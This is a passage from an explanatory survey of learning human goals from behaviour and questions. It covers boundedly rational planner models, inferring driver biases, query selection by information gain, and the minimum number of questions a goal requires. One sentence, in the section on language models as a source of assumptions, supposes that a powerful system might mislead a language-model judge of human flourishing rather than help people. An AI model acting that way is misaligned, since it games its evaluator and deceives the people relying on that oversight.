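- hyperbolic discounting without foreseeing temptation
- hyperbolic discounting while planning around temptation
- overconfidence that moves would go as intended
- underconfidence about the same thing

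A sixth was perfectly rational, and the team made a noisy version of each, for twelve in total. They scored each learner by planning optimally with the rewards it had inferred and measuring the true reward the plan earned, as a percentage of the maximum.

| How the learner modelled the demonstrator | Five biased demonstrators | Their noisy versions | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assuming perfect rationality | 86 | 55 | 67 |
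| Network, assuming Boltzmann rationality | 75 | 84 | 80 |
| Network, planner learned from tasks with known rewards | 87 | 93 | 90 |
| Network, planner learned from a near-optimal start | 87 | 85 | 86 |
| Exact calculation, assuming near-perfect rationality | 95 | 56 | 72 |

Averaged over all twelve, learning the planner beat the Boltzmann assumption by about 10 points with known rewards and by about 7 without them. The benefit is less clear for the systematic biases that motivated the work. When the biased demonstrators made no random slips, learning their biases was no better than assuming they had none. Shah and colleagues suspect this is because these demonstrators still ended up at the best square, and knowing its location was enough to do well. When the biased demonstrators also made random slips, learning the planner beat the Boltzmann assumption by 9 points with known rewards, but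 by only about 1 with the near-optimal start.

The last row of the table shows why the team was cautious. A neural network only approximates planning, and the approximation hurts performance. For biased demonstrators without noise, an exact calculation that wrongly assumed near-perfect rationality did better than the networks that had learned the bias. For the perfectly rational demonstrator, it scored 98%, compared with less than 90% for the networks. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss was much larger than the benefit of learning the planner, and that for the foreseeable future systems would need to combine flexible learning with what researchers already know about human biases. They also warned that their tasks were simple and that real people probably have different biases in different kinds of task.

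Another result illustrates the impossibility theorem. When the team skipped the initial training on a rational planner, the score fell to about 3%. Yet this version was more accurate at predicting the perfectly rational demonstrator's moves in grids with rearranged walls (72% against 64%). Its planner and rewards together fitted the behaviour well, but the rewards were useless as a goal.

### Models with particular limits built in

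A developer can follow Shah and colleagues' advice by specifying the kind of limit a person has and letting the learner infer the limit's strength, the person's goal, or both. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) assumes that a person searches for a plan with limited effort, carries out part of it and then plans again. For each candidate goal, the learner simulates such partial plans and extends them as it observes new actions. It can therefore recognise a goal from a plan that fails, as when a player wastes a key on the wrong door. In tests with simulated planners, it inferred goals more accurately than Bayesian IRL.

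*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2024) treats how much a person thinks as unknown. It models their reasoning as an algorithm that improves its answer step by step, and infers the number of steps jointly with the goal. The tests included routes through mazes, human utterances and human chess games. The method matched or outperformed Boltzmann models, and the inferred number of steps correlated with chess players' skill. This is evidence from real people that a learner can measure a limit on thinking. However, chess is an easy case in one respect, because the players' goal is normally known in advance.

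Banerjee and colleagues turned IRL around by giving the learner the true reward function and having it infer what a driver tends to overlook. In their model, a driver plans as if only some of the objects on the road existed. The probability of attending to a particular set of objects C is proportional to

exp(V(C) − |C| + H(C))

V(C) is the true expected return of the plan the driver makes when considering only the objects in C. |C| is the number of those objects, which serves as the penalty for attention. H(C) is the driver's bias towards or against noticing certain kinds of object.

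They simulated 1,000 drivers in a small grid world, each with different biases about ice, traffic cones and parked cars. The learner recovered the biases about ice and cones well from 125 drives by each driver, but had trouble recovering the bias about parked cars. Hitting a parked car lowers the return so much that drivers tend to notice one whatever their bias. For example, if noticing a car raises the expected return by 60 and the driver has a bias of −50 against noticing it, the exponent for noticing is still 60 − 1 − 50 = 9. This gives odds of about 8,000 to 1 in favour of noticing, so the driver behaves almost exactly like an unbiased one.

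The team then tested the method on ten scenes from real traffic recorded by Waymo, a self-driving car company. The surrounding vehicles followed their recorded paths, but the 215 drivers whose biases the learner had to infer were simulated. With about 12 minutes of driving from each, the learner could recover three biases concerning the relative motion of other vehicles. So the calculation works in realistic traffic if the learner already knows what the driver wants and which biases are possible. Banerjee and colleagues left two harder problems for later work: testing the method on human drivers, and inferring rewards and biases together.

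Inexperience is another kind of limit. Someone who is new to films may try several genres before discovering a taste for thrillers, and a system that assumes the early choices reflect settled tastes will misjudge what the person likes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* contains proofs about what an observer can learn from such a person, but no experiments with people or simulations. One set of proofs assumes only that the person's average shortfall from the best choice shrinks towards zero over time. The observer can then identify the favourite genre but, as with the guest who always takes tea, can't tell how the others compare.

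The observer can learn more if the viewer follows the Boltzmann formula and the viewer's estimates of each genre's value become accurate over time. The observer counts how often the viewer picks each genre and inverts the formula. Suppose β = 1 and the choices settle at 70% thrillers, 20% comedies and 10% documentaries. Thrillers are then worth ln(70/20) = 1.25 more than comedies, and comedies are worth ln(20/10) = 0.69 more than documentaries. The viewer's early mistakes matter less as the record grows, so the average error shrinks. The observer has to know β, and needs a longer record if the viewer rarely picks some genres.

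When a person's limits don't show in one setting, the observer can try another. In *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026) looked for tasks that reveal how far ahead someone plans and how much they remember. In their task, each branching point of a tree hides a gain or loss of 2 or 4 points. Before choosing a path, the planner can reveal as many values as it likes, losing 1 point each time. The team simulated six types of planner, which looked one, two or three steps ahead and remembered the last two or five values. The observer knew the rewards and the planner's general design, and had to infer its type.

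On a tree with two levels, the six types behaved alike, so the observer was right only 17% of the time, no better than guessing. Accuracy rose to 65% with three levels, 80% with four and 88% with five. But for four of the six types, the three-level tree gave the most information per click.

Together, these methods suggest a way around the impossibility theorem. An observer could first measure a person's limits in a game where the points define the goal, then use those limits to infer the person's goals elsewhere. Shah and colleagues' learner did this when it was given some of the rewards. Whether limits measured in one setting apply in another needs testing, since a chess player who thinks ten moves ahead may still plan badly for retirement.

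### Language models as a source of assumptions

Every day, people judge which parts of one another's behaviour reflect goals and which are mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share normative assumptions. People's writing, from novels to apologies, reflects these assumptions, so a language model trained on enough text can learn many of them.

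For example, a grandmaster who leaves a piece undefended in a championship has almost certainly blundered, while one who does so against a six-year-old may be trying to lose. A reader can't tell these cases apart from the moves alone, but can from a sentence about the setting, provided they know that championships offer prize money and that adults sometimes let children win. Even GPT-3, now years out of date, could give sensible answers to informal questions of this kind.

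This reply is consistent with the impossibility theorem. Text contains people's judgments of behaviour as well as descriptions of it, and a developer who relies on a language model assumes those judgments are a good guide. That is still a normative assumption, but nobody has to write out its contents. The reply therefore weakens Christiano's claim that a model of human mistakes would be about as hard to write as a complete model of human behaviour.

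Robotics provides some evidence that the approach is useful. In *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025) had people demonstrate tasks one to three times by remote control. A vision-language model, which handles images as well as text, proposes intentions that could explain a demonstration, such as putting the utensils in the pot upright in order of size, and writes each one as a short program. A planner then works out what else a person with that intention might reasonably have done, and scores the proposal by how well it explains what the person actually did. The model uses the scores to revise its proposals.

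Suppose a person carries a mug to a coaster and keeps it upright all the way. They may only have wanted the mug on the coaster, but if most of the easy ways to do that would tip the mug at some point, the movement is better evidence that they also intended to keep it upright. Similarly, a detour suggests an extra goal only if a more direct route was available.

The method raised the success rate by 34 percentage points after one demonstration and 28 after three, compared with systems in which a vision-language model planned without this scoring. The improvement came from combining the model's suggestions with an explicit account of how people act, so the suggestions alone were probably not reliable enough. Zandonati and colleagues used the Boltzmann formula for both the choice of strategy and the movement, so their planner allowed only for random mistakes. The experiment therefore leaves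 open whether a language model can recognise systematic ones.

There are two reasons to doubt the wider proposal. First, a language model that judges behaviour from a written description depends on the writer, who may already have interpreted the behaviour. In "Alice gave in and bought a doughnut", for example, the words "gave in" already judge what she did. Second, a powerful system that pursues a goal stated in words could exploit any looseness in the wording. If a separate language model judges whether people are flourishing, the system may find it easier to mislead that model than to help the people.

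Shared assumptions can also be wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann note that psychologists discovered many biases only recently and that people tend to overlook their own. A model that learns from ordinary writing may miss the same biases, including people's failure to foresee consequences decades away. But the model has also learned from psychologists' work, and it might apply their findings more consistently than most people do.

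Where people disagree about what is rational, the model's answer will depend on whose writing it learned from and how its developers later trained it. Asking the person concerned doesn't entirely solve this. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's judgements of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

Language models should be able to exclude the absurd pairs, because people rarely describe one another as following a list of actions for no reason, or as wanting the opposite of what they do and always failing to get it. Choosing between two familiar explanations will be harder. For example, some writers put off a paper because they procrastinate, and others because they don't care about it. General knowledge of people gives a learner sensible starting probabilities for the two, but it needs evidence about a particular writer to tell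 which is true of them.

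## Choosing which question to ask

To find out whether a particular writer is procrastinating or doesn't care about the paper, a system could simply ask. Researchers call each question a query, and an assistant that has to book a flight could use several kinds:

| Kind of query | Example | What the answer adds |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no question about a feature | "Do you need to check a suitcase?" | Settles one feature, but not how much it matters |
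| Comparison of two outcomes | "Would you rather leave at 5 a.m. for $90 or at noon for $140?" | Shows which outcome is better, but not by how much |
| Rating | "How good is this itinerary, from 1 to 10?" | Shows the strength of a preference, if the person uses the scale consistently |
| Correction | The assistant proposes an itinerary and the user changes the departure time | Shows a fault in the proposal and one way to fix it |
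| Open question | "What matters to you on this trip?" | Can bring up things the assistant had not considered |

Most users will put up with only a few questions, so the assistant needs a way to tell which are worth asking.

### Questions about utilities

Decision analysts worked on this problem before roboticists did. They help people with hard choices by finding out how much each person values the possible outcomes. These values, called utilities, do much the same job as rewards. One method, the standard gamble, measures a utility by the risk a person would take. Suppose a traveller likes a direct flight best, missing the trip least, and a flight with a long stopover somewhere in between. The analyst sets the best and worst utilities at 1 and 0, then offers a choice between the stopover for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of the direct flight and a 30% chance of missing the trip.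 A traveller who takes the stopover values it at 0.7 or more. The analyst changes the odds until the traveller has no preference, then starts again with the next outcome.

This takes too long when there are many outcomes. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, studied decisions about prenatal testing, where a test can reveal a condition such as Down's syndrome but adds to the risk of miscarriage. Their model had 108 outcomes. Clinicians often avoided the interviews by using one set of utilities for everyone, which led to the advice that all women over 35 should have a test.

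Chajewska and colleagues instead used the recorded utilities of 51 pregnant women to form a prior for the next woman. Their system updates this prior after each answer, then picks the question with the highest value of information, which is how much the answer would improve the decision on average. A question has value only if some answer would change the recommendation. The system therefore asks about odds at which two courses of action would be equally good, and each question can be about a different outcome.

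In tests on the recorded utilities, the system needed between two and nine questions on average, depending on the woman's age and how much loss it could accept. The questions were also fairly easy to answer. People's answers are least reliable when the odds in a question are close to the point at which they would have no preference, and the odds in these questions were on average 0.21 away from that point.

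Choosing questions one at a time, always taking the best next one, can fail, however. Suppose a host is picking a restaurant for a guest. The Italian place is worth 6 whatever the guest's tastes. The Thai place is worth 10 if the guest both likes spicy food and eats fish, and 0 otherwise, and the host thinks each of these is 50% likely. Without asking, the Thai place is worth 2.5 on average. A yes to either question raises that to 5, which is still less than 6, so neither question alone can change the decision, and each has a value of zero. But a host who asks both will choose the Thai place a quarter of the time and get 7 on average, 1 more than without asking.

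Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, avoids this trap by planning whole sequences of questions. In a POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, the agent cannot see the state, which here is the person's unchanging utility function. Each question carries a penalty and provides some information, and making a decision ends the process. The model also allows for wrong answers, with a fixed probability of a mistaken yes or a mistaken no. The drawback is the amount of calculation. Boutilier had to approximate the best plan because there are infinitely many possible utility functions and infinitely many odds to ask about.

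Roboticists began asking people questions because some behaviour, such as aggressive driving, is hard to demonstrate. People also find it hard to say how much reward a movement deserves, so Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues had them compare pairs of complete movements, called trajectories (*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, 2017). Their system generates the pairs itself and picks the one whose answer should rule out as much of the space of candidate reward functions as possible. In simulated driving, it found the reward function faster than methods that did not select their questions or did not generate them.

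### Expected information gain

Expected information gain measures how much a question should reduce uncertainty about the goal, whether or not a decision depends on it. Unverifiable World's *The Human at the Console* traces the idea to Lindley, who proposed it in 1956, ten years before Howard's theory of the value of information. For a query q with possible answers a, the formula is

EIG(q) = H(goal) − Σₐ P(a) H(goal | a)

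The first term is the entropy before the question, and the second is the average entropy after the answer, with each possible answer weighted by its probability.

Suppose the booking assistant thinks the user cares most about a low fare, a late start, a short journey or having no changes, and considers all four equally likely. The entropy of the user's goal is then log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The assistant could offer a cheap flight at noon with a slow connection, or an expensive direct flight at 5 a.m. A user who cares most about the fare or a late start will take the first, and one who cares most about a short journey or no changes will take the second. Either answer leaves two equally likely goals, which have an entropy of 1 bit, so the comparison yields 2 − 1 = 1 bit of information.

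The assistant could instead ask, "Is the fare what matters most?" A yes, with probability ¼, leaves no uncertainty. A no, with probability ¾, leaves three goals and log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits. The gain is

2 − (¼ × 0 + ¾ × 1.585) = 0.81 bits

The comparison is the better question here, but that depends on the probabilities the assistant starts with. If it assigns a 50% chance to the fare mattering most and divides the rest equally among the other three goals, the question about the fare yields 1 bit and the comparison only 0.92.

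Information gain also differs from value of information. The host's questions about spicy food and fish each provide 1 bit, so a host who chooses questions by information gain will ask them even though neither answer alone can change the decision. The host might also ask about the guest's taste in music, which has no bearing on dinner, if it is part of the goal the host is trying to learn. *APReL* (2021), a software library for learning rewards from comparisons, includes information gain and several alternative rules. One chooses questions by regret, which suits developers who want the best behaviour and do not need the whole reward function.

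### Questions that are hard to answer

The flight example assumed that the user always answers correctly. If one answer in ten is wrong, the comparison yields only 0.53 bits. How often people answer wrongly depends on the question, and an equivalent form of the formula makes this easier to see:

EIG(q) = H(answer) − Σ P(goal) H(answer | goal)

The first term is the learner's uncertainty about the person's answer. The second is the person's uncertainty when answering, averaged over the possible goals. A good question has an answer that the learner can't predict but the person can give with confidence.

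To calculate the second term, the learner needs a behaviour model for answers. Researchers usually apply Boltzmann rationality to the two options, using the total reward of each as its value.

*Asking Easy Questions* describes a robot that has to learn how fast it should reach for a plate. It treats every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second as equally likely to be the person's favourite. Asking whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 would rule out half the range if the answer were correct, but people can't see the difference. Suppose that a movement loses 1 point for each metre per second between its speed and the favourite, and that β = 1. Someone whose favourite speed is 2 will pick the slower movement only 55% of the time. The table compares this question with two others, in bits.

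| The two movements | Robot's uncertainty about the answer | Person's uncertainty when answering | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same movement twice | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second | 1 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| 2.5 and 7.5 metres per second | 1 | 0.26 | 0.74 |

A robot that considered only its own uncertainty would rate all three questions equally, although the last is about a hundred times as informative as the second. Volume removal, the rule Sadigh and colleagues used, has this fault. It scores a question with two options as 1 − (p₁² + p₂²), where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities the robot gives to the two answers. All three questions in the table score 0.5, the highest possible. *Asking Easy Questions* includes a proof that showing the same movement twice is always optimal under this rule. The rule worked in practice only because the search for the best question tended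 to settle on some other pair.

The researchers who gave that proof also tested both rules on people. Fifteen participants answered questions about a simulated car and a simulated robot that tossed objects into baskets, and twelve answered questions about a real robot arm. In each task, participants answered 15 questions chosen by each rule, in a random order and without knowing which rule had chosen each question. They found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. They also preferred the behaviour learned from those questions in the two simulated tasks, but the researchers did not check this preference for the real arm.

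Another remedy is to let people answer "About Equal". The model for this answer includes a threshold for the smallest difference a person can notice. With the threshold used in the team's simulations, simulated people choose "About Equal" 46% of the time when the options are equally good, but 4% of the time when one is better by 4 points. The answer is therefore evidence that the two rewards are close. Allowing this answer made wrong answers rarer under both rules, but choosing questions by information gain still led to faster learning.

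### Wrong assumptions about how people answer

Learning from answers requires a behaviour model, so it can go wrong in the same way as learning from demonstrations. A learner that asks the short-sighted person to choose between the two doors will hear "door A" 73% of the time and draw the same false conclusion as it would from watching the person.

A better question can avoid the problem. The learner could describe the prize and ask whether the person would rather have that or the reward behind door A. The person no longer needs foresight, because the question states both outcomes, and someone who values the prize at 10 will almost always choose the prize. This works only if the learner knows which consequences the person overlooks and can describe them. People may also overlook part of what a comparison shows. Someone who compares two videos of a robot carrying coffee may watch the cup and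 miss how close the arm comes to a laptop.

Misjudging how often people make mistakes affects both how the learner interprets an answer and what it asks for. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues tested this in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2023), using small simulated grids where a simulated person could give demonstrations, compare trajectories or stop the robot partway. One learner always assumed β = 1. Another first estimated β from 20 pieces of feedback on tasks whose rewards it knew. When the simulated people made many mistakes, the learner that had estimated β inferred the rewards much more accurately.

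Setting β too high did more harm than setting it too low. If a person never makes mistakes, the true reward function fits their feedback as well as any other at every β, so a low value does little harm. But when a person makes a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises.

Estimating β also helped with some systematic biases. It lowered the learner's regret when the simulated people discounted the future too steeply, but not when they were too optimistic about what their actions would achieve. Even where it helped, the learner often did much worse than one that knew the exact bias. An extremely short-sighted person could behave in a way that many reward functions explained equally well, in which case no choice of β would identify the right one.

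Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations gave more information than comparisons only when people were fairly reliable. When people acted very suboptimally, comparisons gave more, even with the same β for both. This was the most surprising result, because a person giving a demonstration chooses among all possible trajectories and not just two, which would seem to reveal more.

For example, suppose there are ten routes and two candidate goals. The first route is worth 1 point under one goal, the second is worth 1 point under the other, and all other combinations are worth 0. With β = 1, a demonstrator takes one of the eight uninformative routes 68% of the time, so a demonstration yields 0.05 bits on average. Asking the person to compare the first two routes yields 0.16 bits, because it excludes the other eight. The gap closes as people become more reliable, and demonstrations yield more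 than comparisons when there are many candidate goals. A perfect choice among ten routes could distinguish ten goals, yielding 3.3 bits, while a comparison yields at most 1.

This undermines the common approach, used in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), of starting with demonstrations and then refining the result with comparisons. If demonstrating is hard enough, a learner may do better to begin with comparisons. It can only determine this with a good estimate of β for each kind of feedback.

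Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven people, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five assigned reward functions. The team deliberately made the demonstration controls hard to use precisely. People answered the comparisons almost perfectly but demonstrated less well, and estimating β helped most when the learner could choose between asking for a demonstration and asking for a comparison. The study was small, and the team knew which rewards people were pursuing because it had assigned them. Estimating β is harder without that knowledge, and the team left that problem for later work.

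### Asking about what the demonstrations left out

Two studies from 2026 tested robots that work out what a person's demonstrations failed to convey and then ask about it. Someone teaching a robot arm to carry a mug of coffee might guide it so that the mug stays upright every time, but the arm passes a laptop sometimes at a safe distance and sometimes very close. They may not care about the laptop, or they may have been too busy with the mug to think about it.

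*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses this variation as evidence of which features people controlled carefully. A feature that people control carefully varies little between demonstrations, while one they neglect varies a lot. The robot compares each feature's variation with what it would expect if people had controlled the feature and if they had neglected it. A language model first removes features that probably don't matter, such as the distance to an apple. The robot then names the feature it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations that take it into account.

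Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. The researchers told them the four objectives in advance: keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and keep away from the laptop and from people. Each participant gave three demonstrations in each of two tasks under three conditions. In the first condition, the robot asked for demonstrations without comment. In the second, it first showed the movement it currently rated best, and in the third, it named the feature it was uncertain about. The table shows how the new demonstrations changed the quality of the robot's behaviour, on a scale where 1 is the gap between the best and worst movements in the test set.

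| What the robot did before asking | Average change |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.018 |
| Showed its current best movement | −0.016 |
| Named the feature | +0.021 |

The gain is small, and most of it seems to come from how the robot interpreted the demonstrations. After naming a feature, the robot assumed that people had attended mainly to that feature in the new demonstrations and to the other features in the original ones. Without this assumption, even the demonstrations that followed an explanation made the robot worse, by 0.017. When the team applied the assumption to all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer statistically significant. But the assumption is justified only if the robot has told people which feature to focus on. People who only watched the robot move often misidentified what it had failed to learn.

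Naming the feature did not reduce the participants' workload. Five participants preferred it, five preferred to see the robot's movement, and two preferred no guidance.

Later in the year, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) replaced the extra demonstrations with comparisons. A robot that starts from the first demonstrations may be confidently wrong about the features people neglected, and must use its early questions to correct the error. The new method changes the prior before the robot asks anything. It keeps what the robot learned about the features people controlled well, discards what the robot learned about the neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant ones have weights near zero. Most of the remaining uncertainty then concerns the neglected features, so choosing questions by information gain leads the robot to ask about them.

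In simulations, this prior improved the robot's behaviour by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with the usual method. A study with twelve people then tested the revised prior and the explanations separately. Each participant used both the ordinary and the revised prior, with and without an explanation of what the robot needed to learn, and answered ten comparisons for each of two tasks in all four conditions.

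Both changes significantly improved the reward that the robot learned, and each helped more when combined with the other. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the participants' workload. But they did not make participants feel significantly better able to tell the robot what it needed to know, and the participants' rankings of the four conditions showed no clear favourite.

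In both user studies, the robot started with the correct list of neglected features, so the studies did not test whether a robot can find those features from real people's demonstrations. The researchers also scored the robot against objectives they had assigned to participants, so the results show how well people can convey a goal they have just been told, which may be easier than conveying one of their own.

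In the simulations where the demonstrations had neglected only one feature, explained questions helped at first, but the robot's behaviour got worse as it asked more of them. If people judge two movements only by the distance to a person, the robot can't learn from their answers how to weigh that distance against the distance to the laptop. One participant was not "sure how much to prioritize" the named feature over the others. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the explanation as the robot becomes more certain, but they have not yet tested when to do so, or whether changing the instructions partway through would confuse people.

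## How many questions a goal takes

The robots in these studies asked ten or fifteen questions about a few features. A more complex goal takes more questions, and information theory sets a minimum number, however well the questions are chosen.

### The minimum

An answer can't carry more information than the learner's uncertainty about what the answer will be. For a question with A possible answers, that uncertainty is at most log₂ A bits, which comes to 1 bit for a yes/no question and 2.3 bits for a rating from 1 to 5. T answers therefore carry at most

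T × log₂ A bits

Gao, Zhu and colleagues prove in *RE-SEARCH* (2026) that this holds even when each question depends on the earlier answers and some answers are wrong. The learner picks each question using only what it already knows, so only the answers add information. The proof therefore adds up the most information each answer can carry. Anything the learner knew before the first question counts separately.

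Identifying a goal with certainty means removing all uncertainty about it, so the learner must ask at least as many questions as the goal's entropy in bits divided by the number of bits each answer provides.

Suppose an assistant is helping someone choose a home, and twenty considerations could matter, such as rent, noise, daylight and the distance to a school. Each has one of ten levels of importance, all equally likely, and knowing one level doesn't help the assistant guess another. That makes 10²⁰ possible goals, with an entropy of 20 × log₂ 10 = 66.4 bits. The assistant needs at least 67 yes/no answers, all of them correct, to identify the goal.

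The learner can come close to this minimum if every answer is correct. "Is noise above level 5?" cuts ten levels to five, and two or three more such questions find the right one. That takes 3.4 questions per consideration on average, or 68 for all twenty. *Noisy (Binary) Searching* (2021) cites a general result by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, that a learner free to ask any yes/no question can keep the average number within one question of the entropy.

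Wrong answers raise the minimum number of questions. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) explains that if a person answers wrongly with probability e, each yes/no answer carries at most 1 − H(e) bits, where H(e) is the entropy of two possibilities with probabilities e and 1 − e.

| Share of wrong answers | Bits per answer | Minimum for the twenty considerations |
|---|---|---|
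| None | 1 | 67 |
| 10% | 0.53 | about 125 |
| 20% | 0.28 | about 240 |
| 25% | 0.19 | about 350 |
| 50% | 0 | no number is enough |

Tolerating some risk of a wrong result only slightly reduces the number of questions needed. For the related problem of finding an item's place in a long ordered list, *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) proves that accepting a 5% chance of failure lowers the minimum number of questions by only about 5%.

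The higher error rates in the table are realistic for some questions. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of answers from a language model, then repeated some of the comparisons three days later. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 cases. If people err independently at a rate e, two attempts agree with probability (1 − e)² + e², so 68% agreement corresponds to an error rate of 20%. When the first preference was slight, people repeated it in only 17 of 29 cases, which corresponds to an error rate of about 29%. At that rate, the twenty considerations would take more than 500 questions. The sample is small, and some people may have changed their minds between sessions.

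People's answers to important questions can also change. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) reports that people who were asked several times which of the same two patients should get a kidney did not always choose the same one.

### Why real questions do worse

The minimum for noisy answers assumes a series of questions designed so that later ones help catch earlier errors. A simpler method is to repeat each question and take the majority answer. If 10% of answers are wrong, asking each of 67 questions nine times takes 603 answers, almost five times the minimum, and still leaves a 6% chance of getting at least one of the 67 wrong. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009) shows that the repetitions needed per question grow with the logarithm of the number of questions, and offers a more sophisticated method that avoids this growth.

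Repetition also depends on errors being independent. Someone who overlooks a distant consequence will probably overlook it all nine times.

Questions also get harder to answer as the system learns. Once it has a rough estimate of what a person wants, most of the remaining questions compare options the person values almost equally, and people answer those least reliably. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) recommends asking about such pairs because they are the most ambiguous, but each answer tends to provide less information.

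The learner also has to think of good questions. Gao and colleagues tested this with a game in which a language model sees the problem that a research paper addresses and has to work out the paper's solution by asking up to 100 questions. A second model, which has read the paper, answers each one with "yes", "no" or "unknown", so 100 answers could carry up to 158 bits. Judges scored the guesses from 1 to 10. Across six models, the first ten questions raised the score by 1.3 to 3.2 points, and the next twenty raised it by only 0.2 to 0.8. Three of the models gained almost nothing from the last seventy.

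The weaker models improved by more than a point when they could choose from questions that several models had proposed, so they were better at recognising a good question than inventing one. The strongest model, GPT-5.4, kept improving to the end, and newer models may well stall less. The game is about research ideas, but an assistant that doesn't think to ask about noise will have the same trouble helping someone find a home.

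### Counts from experiments

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and game-playing programs on human comparisons. A person watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. Each choice took 3 to 5 seconds on average. A neural network learned a reward function from the choices while the robot or program trained on the latest version of that function.

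The table sets their counts beside two from 2026 and one from 2025.

| What the system had to learn | Who answered | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Each of eight simulated robot tasks, such as running | People | 700 |
| Each of seven Atari games | People | 5,500 |
| A backflip | The researchers | 900 |
| Running on one leg | The researchers | 800 |
| Driving level with other cars in a game | The researchers | about 1,300 |
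| Opening a window with a robot (2025) | Five volunteers | 400 |
| One user's preferences over eight effects of an assistive robot (2026) | Simulated users | 413 to 958 |
| Better answers to general requests (2026) | A model of human choices | under 20,000 |

With 700 comparisons, Christiano and colleagues' robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. That is a lot of answers for such simple goals, since the true rewards were short formulas involving distances, positions and velocities. But the network wasn't given a list of what might matter, so it had to learn from the clips which aspects of a movement were relevant.

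Some of the questions are needed because people make mistakes in their answers. On most of the robot tasks, a human answer was between 50% and 100% as useful as an error-free one. In the games, 5,500 human answers often did about as well as 3,300 error-free ones.

When Christiano and colleagues asked all their questions at the start of training, the results were much worse. In Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. Clips of its early play contained little evidence about what good play looks like.

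The assistive-robot figures come from Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*. Their learner had to predict, with at most 10% error, which of two outcomes a simulated user would prefer. It needed 958 comparisons when they were chosen at random, 563 when chosen by information gain, and 413 when chosen by the team's own rule. With a real device, the user would have to try each new setting, which Park and Collins estimate would take two minutes, so even 413 comparisons would take almost 14 hours.

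Language models need many more comparisons because they answer requests of every kind. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that got the same improvement from fewer than 20,000 comparisons as a standard method got from 200,000. It updates the model continuously and selects answers for comparison when its estimates of their quality are uncertain. A larger model trained on human judgements made the comparisons, so the result doesn't show how well the method works with real people. The paper's estimate that a million comparisons could replace a billion is an extrapolation.

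### Prior knowledge and shared structure

The minimum of 67 questions applies when the assistant has no prior information about people. Suppose it can predict the importance of each consideration with 70% confidence and assigns equal probability to the other nine levels. Each consideration then has an entropy of 1.8 bits instead of 3.3, and the total falls from 66 bits to 37.

The predictions that produce this saving also increase the information needed from people with unusual tastes. Establishing a level that the assistant gave a probability of 0.3/9 takes log₂ 30 = 4.9 bits. Someone who differs from the prediction on all twenty considerations would have to supply 98 bits, about 50% more than if the assistant had made no predictions.

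Experiments confirm that a good prior helps. In the window-opening test in *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a learner that started with a rough hand-written reward succeeded more often after 400 comparisons than PEBBLE, a standard method that started without one. However, the volunteers could see a reward score above each clip, which may have made their answers more consistent than usual. Merker and colleagues' revised prior improved their simulated robots' results by up to 30.8% when the robots could ask only a few questions.

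Shared structure lowers the count in a similar way. If everyone looking for a home belonged to one of 1,000 types, and the type fixed all twenty levels, ten yes/no answers would be enough. But goals can also be more complicated than a list of levels. For example, a garden may matter less to someone who lives near a park. Twenty considerations form 190 pairs, and if each pair needed its own ten-level adjustment, the goal would contain another 631 bits.

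A learner that assumes a goal is simpler than it is may need fewer questions but may never learn the goal correctly. Park and Collins tried a learner that treated the reward as a weighted sum of the eight effects, although the simulated users' preferences were more complicated. Its error levelled off above 10%, while a more flexible learner kept improving.

When tasks share no structure, the number of questions needed grows with each new task. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) considers people and AI systems that must reach approximate agreement on a set of unrelated tasks. In the worst case, the information they must exchange grows at least in proportion to the number of tasks and to the square of the number of participants.

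### Richer answers

Answers with more options can carry more information. If the person could rate the importance of each consideration accurately from 1 to 10, twenty ratings would replace 67 yes/no answers.

People don't rate that accurately. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) identifies 44 cases in a public dataset where someone rated the same answer twice, with scores 15 to 90 points apart. The search covered only large gaps, so it doesn't measure how common they are. Christiano and colleagues also found that people were more consistent at comparing than at scoring. In the robot tasks, comparisons worked better than even perfectly accurate scores, because the scores varied so much in size that they were hard to train the network on.

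Another option is to have people pick the best of several items. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) recommends offering more items when human answers are scarce, and fewer when a machine can easily supply the answers. Picking the best of eight gives up to 3 bits of information. Doing so by knockout takes seven comparisons, but the paper puts the effort at no more than three, which is the number of rounds. This method saves time when a person can spot the best item at a glance, as with pictures, but may not when they have to read eight long answers.

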